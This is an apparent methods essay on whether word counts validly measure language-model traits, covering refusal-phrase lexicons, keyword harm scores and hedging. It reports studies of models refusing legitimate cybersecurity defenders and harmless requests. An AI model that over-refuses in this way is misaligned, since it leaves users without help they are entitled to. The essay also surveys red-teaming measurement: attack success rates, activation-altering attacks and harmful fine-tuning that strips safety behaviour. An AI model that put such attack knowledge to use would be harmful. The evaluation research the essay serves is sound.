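# Construct validity of text-based proxies for AI model behaviour

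## Constructs, proxies and the tests a valid measure must pass

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology. Psychologists can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly, so they infer them from answers to a test and then have to show that the inference holds. Researchers who study language models have the same problem. To find out how cautious or confident a model is, or whether it reconsiders its own reasoning, they often count something in the text it writes, such as refusal phrases, words like "perhaps", or the word "wait". Counting is easy, and everyone who repeats it on the same text gets the same number. But researchers need separate evidence to show whether that number varies with the property or with something correlated with it, such as the length of the answer.

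A construct is a property, such as caution, that researchers must infer because they cannot observe it directly. A proxy is an observable quantity that they use in its place, and a linguistic marker is a word, phrase or countable text feature that serves as a proxy. To check a proxy, researchers compare it with a criterion, an independent measure of the construct, often a set of human ratings. They usually report the result as a correlation coefficient, r, which is 0 when the two measures have no linear relation and 1 or −1 when the relation is perfectly linear. The square of r is the share of variance the two measures have in common. A confound is a factor that influences both the proxy and the criterion, and so makes them correlate without measuring the same thing.

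### Counting "I" to measure narcissism

Many people take frequent use of "I", "me" and "my" as a sign of narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance. Raskin and Shaw (1988), in *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns*, asked 24 men and 24 women to talk for about five minutes on any topic. They counted the pronouns in the transcripts and gave each speaker a questionnaire, the Narcissistic Personality Inventory. Speakers who scored higher tended to use more first-person singular pronouns. In this study, narcissism is the construct, the pronoun count is the proxy and the questionnaire score is the criterion.

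Management researchers then adopted the proxy because executives rarely fill in personality tests, and those who do may slant their answers. The researchers inferred narcissism from company material, using measures such as how often a chief executive said "I" in interviews. *Narcissism and Entrepreneurship*, a review of 23 empirical studies, found two that scored crowdfunding entrepreneurs by the ratio of singular to all first-person pronouns. Both used the 1988 result to justify the measure.

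Carey and colleagues tested the claim on a much larger sample in 2015. They pooled 4,811 people from five laboratories, used five measures of narcissism, and collected language in English and German, in public and private settings and on personal and impersonal topics. The correlation between narcissism and total use of first-person singular pronouns was .02, later corrected to .01, and it was no stronger in any one setting or for any one type of pronoun. Science News, in *Saying ‘I’ and ‘me’ all the time doesn’t make you a narcissist*, described the volunteers as mostly college students, so the result does not strictly rule out a link among chief executives, but it removes the reason for assuming one. *The story of “I” tracking*, a review by Berry-Blunt, Holtzman and colleagues, found the same split between small early studies that supported the link and large later ones that put it near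 zero. Sampling error may explain much of this. With 48 speakers and no true relation, chance alone produces a correlation above .28 or below -.28 about one time in twenty.

In *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*, Tackman, Sbarra and colleagues (2018) pooled data from 4,754 participants from six laboratories in two countries. They found a small but reliable correlation of .10 between depressive symptoms and first-person singular pronouns (95% confidence interval .07 to .13). They then tested whether the link was specific to depression. Negative emotionality, a general proneness to distress, showed a similar pattern of correlations. The link between depression and pronouns shrank substantially when the researchers controlled for negative emotionality, but the link between negative emotionality and pronouns did not when they controlled for depression. A pronoun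 count used as a depression score would therefore mostly measure general distress.

Pronoun use failed as a proxy in two different ways. It did not agree with narcissism, whereas it did agree with depression, but only because of a broader neighbouring construct, negative emotionality. A test that checked only for agreement with depression would have missed this. Holtzman, Klibert and colleagues later compared the correlations in *Notes from the Underground*: .15 for neuroticism (another name for negative emotionality), .14 for rumination, .12 for vulnerable narcissism (the insecure and touchy variety) and .10 for depression. Even the largest accounts for about 2% of the variance in pronoun use. An effect this small can be detected across thousands of speakers but is of very little use to a psychologist assessing one person.

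### What a count is made of

A simple equation keeps these failures apart. Let P be the proxy, C the construct and Z a nuisance factor, meaning any stable influence on the proxy other than the construct:

P = aC + bZ + e

The loading a is how strongly the proxy responds to the construct, and the loading b is how strongly it responds to the nuisance factor. The term e is random noise that differs with each measurement. Suppose for simplicity that P, C and Z all have variance 1 and that C and Z are unrelated. Then a² is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the construct, b² is the share that comes from the nuisance factor, and the rest is noise.

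Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated, whether or not it measures the right thing. On a repeat, the construct C and the steady nuisance Z stay the same and only the error e changes, so the correlation between the two rounds is a² + b². The correlation between proxy and construct is a. If a = .3 and b = .9, the reliability is .09 + .81 = .90, which most researchers would call excellent, but the construct accounts for only 9% of the proxy's variance. Word counts make it easy to mistake reliability for validity because a script always gives the same count for the same text. A more informative test of reliability is to ask the model the same questions again and count words in the new answers, but a steady nuisance, such as a model's habitual wordiness, raises this reliability just as the construct does.

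If the construct C and Z have correlation k, the proxy's correlation with C becomes a + bk. A proxy that does not respond to C at all (a = 0) can therefore look valid. With b = .9 and k = .5, it correlates .45 with C, and this will continue until someone applies it to texts in which C and Z are less strongly correlated.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same letters in *The Proxy Presumption*, a paper on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program computes to represent a text. Researchers have used distances between embeddings as measures of novelty, creativity and bias, which Li and colleagues call "measurement by renaming". They argue that no analysis of the texts alone can separate C from the other factors. Their proof assumes that the construct and the nuisance factors are independent and follow normal distributions of equal spread. Rotating such data leaves its distribution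 unchanged, so an axis that follows the construct and an axis that mixes construct, topic and length fit the texts equally well. An algorithm given only the texts therefore cannot determine which axis is the construct. The proof does not apply directly to word counts, but its practical consequence does, and finding out how large a and b are requires information from outside the count.

### Where the outside information comes from

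Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the classic account of the evidence that can validate a test. Psychologists at the time mostly validated a test by correlating it with a criterion. This is called predictive validity when the criterion is measured later, as when an entrance exam predicts grades, and concurrent validity when it is measured at the same time. Both are forms of criterion validity, which is enough for a user who cares only about the criterion. For example, an employer can use a block-stacking test that identifies good workers without knowing what the test measures.

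Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show that X predicts sweating, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more support, because X might measure academic ambition instead. They therefore add more invented findings. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with loss of mental efficiency under electric shock and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The first three results show convergent validity, the agreement between a proxy and other, independently made measures of the same construct. The near-zero correlations are evidence that the proxy is not measuring a different construct, which is called discriminant validity. Here they count against ambition, because a measure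 of ambition should correlate with class and vocational aim.

Another kind of evidence comes from comparing known groups, which are sets of people or texts that should differ on the construct if the theory is right. Thurstone and Chave checked a scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Similar scores would have cast doubt on the scale. Cronbach and Meehl add that too sharp a separation is also a bad sign, since some churchgoers are lukewarm and some absentees are devout, so a scale that sorted the groups perfectly would be measuring attendance. Likewise, a marker of caution that separates two language models without any overlap may be measuring a difference in writing style.

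Human ratings have the same problem. One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples is a psychiatrist who rates an easygoing patient as rigid, partly because the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. It is not obvious that this judgement should be trusted more than the test it is supposed to validate. A proxy can even become more trusted than its criterion. People first accepted thermometers because the readings agreed with their sense of hot and cold, and now trust the readings over that sense.

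This evidence can set limits on a measure's validity, but it does not yield a single validity score. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates .40 with an arithmetic test. Then at least .40², or 16%, of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity, which leaves at most 84% that does. If the test also correlates .60 with performance on a relevant laboratory problem, a tentative lower limit for the creative share is .60², or 36%. The range from 36% to 84% is wide, but reporting it is more honest than declaring the test "valid". Samuel Messick, whose work in the following decades shaped the American testing standards, combined all these kinds of evidence into one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory together support a particular interpretation and use of the scores. On his view, the same count can be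 adequate for comparing two models but inadequate for deciding which one to release.

### Several traits, several methods

Convergent evidence is weaker when the two measures share a method. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treated reliability and validity as two ends of one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. Counts based on two lists of cautious phrases that share half their entries will agree, but that agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

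Their remedy is to measure at least two traits by at least two methods each and tabulate all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Kelley and Krey's 1934 study of school children produced one of the earliest data sets of this kind, measuring several traits both by classmates' judgements and by a word-association test. The entries for courtesy and honesty are below, with reliabilities in parentheses.

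| | Courtesy, peers | Honesty, peers | Courtesy, association | Honesty, association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peers | (.82) | | | |
| Honesty, peers | .74 | (.80) | | |
| Courtesy, association | .13 | .14 | (.28) | |
| Honesty, association | .06 | .12 | .27 | (.38) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a table. First, the same trait measured by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, but here the correlations are only .13 for courtesy and .12 for honesty. Second, that correlation should exceed those between different traits measured by different methods. Courtesy fails this requirement because the association test for courtesy correlates slightly more with classmates' ratings of honesty (.14) than with their ratings of courtesy. Third, it should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but both values are far below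 the .74 between classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty. Fourth, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used. The association test is unreliable, which lowers all its correlations, but the standard correction would raise .13 and .14 about equally, and the failures would remain. Classmates seem to have formed a general impression of each child and reported it as both courtesy and honesty.

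In the equation, a shared method is a shared Z. In an invented matrix from Campbell and Fiske, two traits correlate .51 when measured by the same method and .22 when measured by different methods. The difference shows the size of the method's effect. One could apply this design to language models by measuring caution and politeness in the same set of answers, using both phrase counts and human ratings for each. If the count of cautious phrases correlates more strongly with the count of polite phrases than with the ratings of caution, it mostly measures phrasing.

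Correlations that are too high with tests of other constructs can also undermine a construct. Campbell and Fiske cite a test of social intelligence whose parts correlated only .23 to .31 with one another, and generally correlated more highly with parts of an ordinary intelligence test. There was little sign that the test measured a separate social ability.

This vocabulary reached machine learning largely through *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), which appeared at a conference on fairness and accountability in 2021. Jacobs and Wallach argued that when software scores people, for instance on risk or creditworthiness, the scores are measurements of constructs and need the same scrutiny as a psychological test. They divided construct validity into seven parts. Face validity concerns whether a measure looks plausible, and content validity whether it covers the whole construct.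 Convergent, discriminant and predictive validity keep roughly their older meanings. Hypothesis validity concerns whether the scores support what is already known about the construct, and consequential validity, which follows Messick, concerns the effects of using the scores. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) applied this scheme to a measure of gender bias in search rankings, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applied it to language models that grade other models' output.

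### Taking length out

The most common confound in model text is length. A longer answer contains more words of every kind, including cautious ones, and length may also influence human ratings. Suppose that a count of cautious phrases correlates .7 with answer length, and that human ratings of caution correlate .6 with length. If length is the only link between the count and the ratings, they will still correlate .7 × .6 = .42, which is at least as high as many published validity coefficients.

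The partial correlation removes the part of each variable that length predicts in a straight-line relation and correlates what is left:

r(M,Y given L) = (r(M,Y) − r(M,L) × r(Y,L)) / √((1 − r(M,L)²) × (1 − r(Y,L)²))

With the figures above, the numerator is .42 − .42, so the partial correlation is zero. If the count and the ratings had correlated .60, the numerator would have been .18 and the denominator √(.51 × .64) = .57. The partial correlation would then have been .32, so some agreement would have remained.

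The same question can be framed as one of incremental validity, which is how much the proxy improves prediction of the criterion once a simpler measure, such as length, is known. In the first case, length alone explains .6², or 36%, of the variance in the ratings, and length plus the phrase count still explains 36%. In the second case, the figure rises from 36% to 42%. The raw correlations, .42 in the first case and .60 in the second, both look respectable, so a researcher who reports only those cannot see that the first marker adds nothing to the prediction from length.

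### When taking it out is the mistake

The calculation assumes that length is a confound that influences both the marker and the outside ratings. But length may instead be a consequence of the construct, since a cautious model adds warnings and exceptions that make its answers longer. If caution drives all three variables, with loadings of .7 for the marker, .6 for the ratings and .9 for length, the marker and the ratings again correlate .42, this time because both measure caution. Length correlates .63 with the marker and .54 with the ratings, so the partial correlation is .12. Controlling for length has then removed most of a genuine relation, because length is itself an effect of caution.

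If the loading for length rises to 1, so that length follows caution perfectly, the three correlations become .7, .6 and .42 and the partial correlation becomes zero, exactly as for the worthless marker. No statistical procedure can distinguish the two cases from those three correlations alone, so the researcher has to know, or find out, which way the influence runs.

The pronoun studies contain both situations. Tackman and colleagues held negative emotionality constant to see whether depression had its own link to the use of "I". The link shrank, and because general distress plausibly contributes to both depressive symptoms and the use of "I", this counts against reading the word as a marker of depression specifically. Holtzman and colleagues found that rumination accounts for part of the link between neuroticism and "I". If neurotic people use the word more because they ruminate more, holding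 rumination constant would make neuroticism look less connected to language than it is.

A variable can also be part of the construct by definition. Controlling for length when measuring thoroughness, for example, removes part of what thoroughness means. Campbell and Fiske made the general point that whether a response habit is a trait or an unwanted influence depends on what the tester wants to measure. A study of acquiescence measures the tendency to agree with any statement, which would distort the results of an attitude survey.

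Sometimes a variable that complicates measurement is a cause of the construct. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined attempts to extract general capabilities from models' scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The extracted capability was often a stand-in for model size. But larger models tend to be better at mathematics, for example, so removing the effect of size from the scores would also remove real differences in ability. Kearns instead lets size influence capabilities and capabilities influence scores, allows for measurement error, and reports better predictions on unseen benchmarks. This improvement suggests that where a variable is placed in the causal model can matter more than whether it is controlled for.

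### Does a valid measure need a cause behind it?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argued in *The Concept of Validity* that the correlational tradition had the wrong idea of validity. They proposed that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, a phrase count does not measure caution if it correlates with caution only because the cautious answers in one data set happen to be long, however high the correlation. Validity research should therefore focus less on how the attribute relates to other attributes and more on the process by which it affects the score.

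Cronbach and Meehl answered a related objection half a century before Borsboom. The psychologist Anne Anastasi had called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion, and they replied that an inference from a pattern of correlations is ordinary inductive reasoning. Their reply also partly answers Borsboom. If anxiety causes the scores on test X, then X should correlate with tenseness and with trouble under stress but not with social class. If ambition causes them, the pattern should differ. The observed pattern is therefore evidence about the cause, even though it is not what makes the test valid. Cronbach and Meehl describe how a researcher might come to believe the causal claim in Borsboom's definition.

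The reply is weakest when two causal explanations predict the same correlations, as the two readings of length do. In such cases, an experiment helps more than another correlation. Cronbach and Meehl valued a retest after a deliberate intervention more than one without an intervention, and language models make such interventions easy. A researcher can tell a model to be more careful while keeping its answers the same length, or to pad its answers without changing the advice, and see which instruction changes the count.

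Borsboom's other condition, that the attribute must exist, is harder to meet for a language model than for a person. It is an open question whether "confidence" or "reflection" names a single thing inside the model. A researcher can avoid this question by claiming only criterion validity, for instance that the count predicts how cautious human readers will find the text. This claim requires no hidden attribute, but it doesn't support the conclusion that the model itself is cautious.

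*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, argues that a measurement model fitted to differences between people supports causal conclusions only about those differences, not about what happens within any one person. Similarly, a text marker may rank twenty models correctly by caution and still miss when one of them becomes more cautious from one prompt to the next. Only data on single responses from the same model can reveal this failure.

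## Refusal phrases as a measure of refusal and harm

Language models trained for safety often decline harmful requests in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Researchers therefore detect refusals with a program that searches each response for a fixed list of such phrases, called a lexicon, and records a refusal if it finds any of them. In red teaming, where researchers try to make a model produce harmful output, many studies count every response that contains none of the phrases as a successful attack and call the share of such responses the attack success rate.

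Andy Zou and colleagues used a list of refusal phrases in a 2023 paper on automated attacks, and by the following year the method was routine. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cited eight earlier studies as precedent and used 13 phrases. *WildGuard* (2024), which presented a set of moderation tools, took entries such as "my main goal" and "please refrain" from wordings that recurred in refusals read by hand. A list that follows Zou's has 37 entries, including "never", "is not" and "OpenAI", which can occur in almost any text. Because the lists differ, two studies that report a refusal rate may have counted different things.

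Researchers have used refusal phrases to measure three constructs: whether the model declined the request, whether its output is harmful, and how cautious the model is in general. These can differ within a single response. One model, asked how to make a bomb, agreed and then gave a recipe for a sauce, so it neither refused nor produced anything dangerous. A model that answers a medical question in full, with careful warnings, is cautious without refusing.

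### Whether the model declined

Researchers disagree about what a refusal is. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) defines an explicit refusal as a response containing a sentence in which the assistant itself says that it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked. The label applies even if the model then complies. Warnings and silent changes of subject do not count. Under the guidelines in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a refusal is any response that declines the central request, openly or by implication. A response that opens with "I can't help with that" and then gives full instructions is a refusal under the first definition but not the second.

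A phrase list is well suited to measuring explicit refusal because explicit refusal depends on wording. Implicit refusal is harder to judge, even for people. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, three annotators labelled 50 responses, and all three agreed on only 39.

Lexicons have done well in some checks against human labels and badly in others. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with human annotators on 90.0% of responses, compared with 96.3% for a trained classifier from the WildGuard tools. These figures cover only responses on which the annotators agreed with one another, which excludes the hardest cases. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports a much weaker result for a 31-phrase list tested on 200 responses from 32 models. The list matched 53 of the 94 refusals the annotators identified. It missed the other 41, mostly because the models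 had declined indirectly, and wrongly counted about four other responses as refusals. The resulting refusal rate was 28.5%, compared with 47% according to the annotators.

The two studies used different models and prompts, so the gap between their results has no single explanation. But the missed refusals show that a list's accuracy depends on how the tested models word their refusals, which developers can change with each new model.

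### Whether the output is harmful

Using the lexicon to measure harm also assumes that a model that does not refuse has done something harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) examined how red-teaming researchers decide what is harmful and how much that decision matters. They reviewed 76 papers, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Fourteen papers used lexical matching, 39 a trained classifier, 35 an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score or classify another model's output) and 13 human annotation, often in combination. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left it to the model that did the scoring.

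Wan and colleagues then ran eight evaluators from this literature on the same outputs: the 37-phrase lexicon, three classifiers and four prompts for an LLM judge. The outputs came from two older open-weight models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, responding to 520 harmful requests from a standard dataset. The researchers used two attacks, one that alters the request and one that alters the model's internal activations.

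The 1,040 responses to the altered requests also had human labels, all from the paper's first author, who wrote the criterion after a pilot round and fixed it before labelling. For severe requests, such as those about weapons or hacking, a response counted as harmful if the model agreed and gave steps towards the goal, even steps that would not work. For milder ones, such as fake news, the text had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. Another annotator might have drawn these lines elsewhere, and with only one, the researchers could not measure how often a second would have agreed. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as one explicit reference point rather than as the truth.

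By those labels, 48 responses (4.6%) were harmful. Depending on the evaluator, the attack success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the responses, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 harmful ones. The evaluators therefore disagreed on most of the responses that an attack success rate is supposed to count.

### High agreement on a rare target

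The lexicon missed seven of the 48 harmful responses and wrongly classified 27 others as harmful.

| | No refusal phrase (counted as success) | Refusal phrase found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful by human label | 41 | 7 | 48 |
| Not harmful by human label | 27 | 965 | 992 |
| Total | 68 | 972 | 1,040 |

The lexicon and the annotator gave the same label to 1,006 responses (96.7%), 41 of them harmful and 965 harmless. Agreement is this high mainly because so few responses were harmful. A program that labelled every response harmless would have agreed with the annotator on 992 responses (95.4%). Wan and colleagues tried a classifier for toxic language that did almost this. They dropped it from the comparison because it flagged only three responses, none of them among the 48 that the annotator labelled harmful. Its agreement with the human labels still works out at 95.1%.

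Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. If p is the observed agreement and q is the agreement expected from two raters who hand out labels at random, each at their own overall rate, then

κ = (p − q) / (1 − q)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here the annotator labels 48 of 1,040 responses harmful and the lexicon 68, so

q = (48/1,040 × 68/1,040) + (992/1,040 × 972/1,040) = .003 + .891 = .894

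and κ = (.967 − .894) / (1 − .894), which is about .69. For the toxicity classifier kappa is about zero. A kappa of .69 is respectable, but well below what 97% agreement suggests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, where phrase matching had to identify refusals rather than harm, agreement was only 90.0% but kappa was .80.

The lexicon's precision, the share of its reported successes that the annotator also counted, is 41/68, or 60%. Its recall, the share of harmful responses that it found, is 41/48, or 85%. In a study using this lexicon, about two in five of the reported "successful attacks" would therefore not be harmful by the annotator's standard, and the reported success rate would be 6.5% instead of the 4.6% given by the annotator's labels. In one example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked to write fake news produced an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered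 Tesla and noted that it was false. The lexicon counted this response as a success because it contained no refusal phrase.

Much of the gap between the lexicon's 97% raw agreement and its 60% precision arises because harmful responses were rare. If half of the 1,040 responses had been harmful and the lexicon had made errors at the same rates, missing 7 in 48 harmful responses and wrongly flagging 27 in 992 harmless ones, its precision would have been 97% and its kappa .83, while its raw agreement would have fallen to 91%. Kappa is thus a better guide than raw agreement, but it also varies with how common the target is, so kappas from datasets with very different rates are hard to compare. Readers can calculate all of these figures from the four counts, which are therefore the most useful results for a study to publish.

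The lexicon's error rates may also change between experiments. When Wan and colleagues altered the models' activations instead of the requests, most responses were compliant. The lexicon gave a success rate of 76.5% for Llama-2, compared with 86.5% to 91.5% from six of the other seven evaluators. For Llama-3, it gave 83.1%, compared with 90.4% to 97.1% from those six. Nobody labelled these outputs by hand, but the likely reason for the gap is that long, compliant answers often contain "never" or "is not", which the lexicon counts as signs of refusal. If so, the lexicon overstates success when most responses are refusals and understates it when most are compliant.

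### Opposite rankings from the same outputs

Errors of this size matter most when researchers compare models. According to the human labels, the attack that alters requests succeeded on 4.2% of Llama-2 responses and 5.0% of Llama-3 responses, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two of the classifiers produced much larger differences, one with a higher success rate for Llama-2 and the other with a higher rate for Llama-3.

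| Evaluator | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Refusal lexicon | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier, which comes from a widely used red-teaming benchmark, made Llama-3 look like the safer model because it missed 16 of that model's 26 harmful responses. Fourteen of those 16 answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The classifier counts an output as harmful only if it is an unambiguous instance of the requested behaviour, which may be a stricter test than the annotator's. The difference it found between the models was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

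OpenAI's moderation service made Llama-3 look more dangerous than the other model, and this difference did survive the correction. The service flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator had not counted as harmful. The lexicon classified 32 of them as refusals, mostly of requests for bombs or other weapons. The service scores the response without the request, and a refusal that mentions a bomb apparently resembles dangerous text. Across both models, the service missed 35 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 45 others, so only 13 of its 58 flags were correct. Its raw agreement with the annotator was still 92%, but its kappa was .21.

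The crude phrase list did better on this comparison than either classifier. It scored the two models within half a point of each other and, unlike the moderation service, could detect a refusal that contained the word "bomb".

### A harm score that rises when the model refuses

The moderation service's error is the whole design of a simpler proxy, the keyword harm score. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, define it as

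harm = min(100, 10 × number of distinct listed keywords in the response)

Their list has 31 keywords for violence, crime, dangerous information, invasion of privacy and deception, including "bomb", "steal", "toxic", "address" and "fake". The program matches keywords even inside other words, so "harmless" counts as a match for "harm".

A polite refusal tends to name the harm in the request it declines. Akram and colleagues give the example of a model that says it cannot address a request because the information would be harmful and illegal. This response matches the keywords "address", "harm" and "illegal" and gets a harm score of 30. Dangerous instructions that contain none of the keywords score 0. The word "illegal" is also on their list of refusal phrases, so one occurrence both marks the response as a refusal and raises its harm score.

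The researchers saw this effect in an experiment on harmful fine-tuning, in which further training on harmful examples removes a model's safety behaviour. They prepared three versions of Llama-2-7B, each with a different defence, and trained each on 500 harmful examples. All three versions refused all ten test prompts before this training, but only two, three and five of them afterwards. The harm score should have risen sharply, but the vocabulary it counted disappeared along with the refusals. The score fell from 24 to 20 in the first version, stayed at 26 in the second and fell from 27 to 19 in the third.

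In the notation of the previous section, refusal vocabulary is a nuisance factor Z with a positive loading b. It is most common where harm is lowest, so the correlation k between harm and Z is negative. If b is large enough, the proxy's correlation with harm, a + bk, is also negative. Collecting more data would reduce random error but not this bias, so it would only make the wrong result look more certain.

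Ten prompts and one run per version are too few to compare the defences. When Akram and colleagues trained the same version twice, it kept 20% of its refusals the first time and 40% the second. The argument against the score follows from the formula and the word list, so it does not depend on those rates. Akram and colleagues draw the same conclusion and rely mainly on OpenAI's moderation score instead. That score is probably an improvement, but the results of Wan and colleagues suggest that it may have the same fault.

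### How cautious the model is in general

Researchers also use refusal counts to rank models by how restrictive they are. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. They searched the responses for patterns such as statements of inability, references to policy and warnings about misuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%.

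Every request came from a legitimate defender, so a higher refusal rate here means more mistakes. The "refusals" also include generic guidance that avoids practical detail, which is different from declining. The figures support the claim that the first model obstructed these users more often. They are much weaker evidence of whether it is more careful with medical advice or with facts it is unsure of.

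In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models for help in evading rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that allowed a justified exception. An LLM judge recorded whether each response helped, deflected or flatly refused, and separately whether it recognised the reasons against the rule. The models refused 75.4% of the requests, although they engaged with those reasons in 57.5% of cases. A refusal count would have missed the second figure, which is closer to what people usually mean by careful judgement.

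Some evidence suggests that models differ in their general readiness to refuse. Pattison and colleagues cite a rank correlation of .89, across 32 models, between a model's safety score and its rate of refusing harmless requests. Refusal counts may therefore rank models quite well by this readiness. But the safety score reflects refusals of requests a model should refuse, so its high correlation with refusals of requests the model should answer is poor discriminant evidence for anything subtler, such as prudence. In a comparison of 25 models described in a later section, refusal phrases correlate negatively with human ratings of caution.

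### When a phrase list is good enough

Researchers still use the lexicon because it costs almost nothing to run, gives the same result every time and can be printed in full for others to check. An LLM judge has none of these advantages to the same degree. One of the judges that Wan and colleagues tested scored harm from 1 to 5, and the success rate it gave was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 but 1.3% if only the top score counted. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Before Refusal*, studied models that refuse harmless questions because they sound dangerous, and pointed out that a judge with the same tendency might refuse to do the grading, which a word search cannot do. They used a phrase list first and had people review the results.

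Matching refusal phrases works best when the construct is explicit refusal and the models decline in standard phrases. Wang and colleagues found that their list caught most refusals of harmless prompts but differed slightly from human labels on harmful ones. They used a classifier for their main safety results and kept the list for tracking trends as they adjusted a model. This is sensible as long as the adjustments do not change how the model phrases refusals. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing deployed chatbots, recommends tailoring the phrases to the application, which should catch some indirect refusals that a borrowed list would miss.

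As a measure of harm, the refusal lexicon gives at best a rough upper estimate of attack success. Even that estimate is valid only if harmful answers rarely contain a listed phrase, which is probably untrue for phrases as common as "never". The estimate is most misleading when successful attacks are rare, because a few jokes or off-topic answers can then make up a large share of the responses counted as successes.

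Comparing refusal rates across models requires a detector whose errors are similar for each model. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) estimated how much cultural knowledge models lose through safety training, detecting refusals with a phrase list followed by a small LLM judge. Checks against human annotators showed that the judge had misclassified long, hedged, off-topic answers as refusals. Correcting this lowered the average loss over 26 models only from 7.3 to 6.2 points, but in one model the loss fell from 20.5% to 1.9%, and in another from 27.3% to 11.6%. These errors came from the judge, but a phrase list would produce the same distortion if one model apologised before declining and another changed the subject. Researchers can correct a refusal rate if they know the detector's error rates, as a later section explains, but to compare models they need those error rates for each model separately.

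## Hedging phrases as a measure of a model's confidence

A refusal phrase is usually part of the refusal itself, so counting such phrases measures refusals fairly directly. Hedges are words or phrases, such as "perhaps" or "it is likely", that soften a claim, and their link to confidence is less direct. When a person says "perhaps", listeners infer that the speaker has some doubt, and many readers infer the same about a language model. If that inference holds, hedges are a convenient measure of confidence, because researchers can read them even when a company hides the model's internal probabilities.

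Researchers have compared hedges with three criteria: whether the answer is correct, how decisive it sounds to people, and how consistently the model repeats it when asked again. These criteria can diverge, since a model that has learned a popular myth may state it flatly and repeat it every time even though it is wrong.

### Hedges and correct answers

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, tested how well hedging tracks whether an answer is correct. They put short factual questions to a range of models and used a small trained program to turn the wording of each answer into a confidence score. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where .50 is chance. On SimpleQA, a deliberately hard question set, the AUROC was .50 for GPT-5 and .62 for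 Claude Sonnet 4 when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also told the models to hedge if unsure, it rose to .82 for Claude Sonnet 4 but only .53 for GPT-5.

Under the same instruction, hedging tracked correctness well in one model and hardly at all in the other. Even the .82 reflects more than hedging, because Tao and colleagues gave answers such as "I don't know" a confidence of zero. A model could therefore raise its AUROC without hedging, by declining the questions it would have got wrong.

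### What people take a hedge to mean

Tao and colleagues also studied how people read hedges. They had four models write answers at five levels of confidence and sampled 10,000 sentences from them. Five crowdworkers rated the confidence of each sentence from 0 to 100. To remove careless ratings, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation at each level using only workers who reliably followed the instructions. They then discarded every rating, from any worker, more than one standard deviation from the mean for its level.

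Filtering kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings (26%). It would have kept about 68% if all workers' ratings had followed a normal distribution with the careful workers' average and spread. Only 1,622 sentences still had the three ratings required for the final dataset.

Careless clicking probably explains part of this loss, but the filter also removes attentive people who read a hedge in an unusual way. Tao and colleagues accept that 30% and 70% could both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". Their scoring program differs from the average rating by about 7 points (root mean squared error) on the remaining sentences. But the researchers had already removed most of the disagreement from those ratings, so the program would probably do worse at predicting how any one reader interprets a sentence.

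Psychologists found long before language models that the same hedging phrase can correspond to very different probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025), a review of how people and models communicate doubt, cites studies in which "possible" corresponded to anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Interpretation also depends on the topic. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. But individuals tend to be fairly consistent in their own use of such words, and a model might be too.

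### Marker internal confidence

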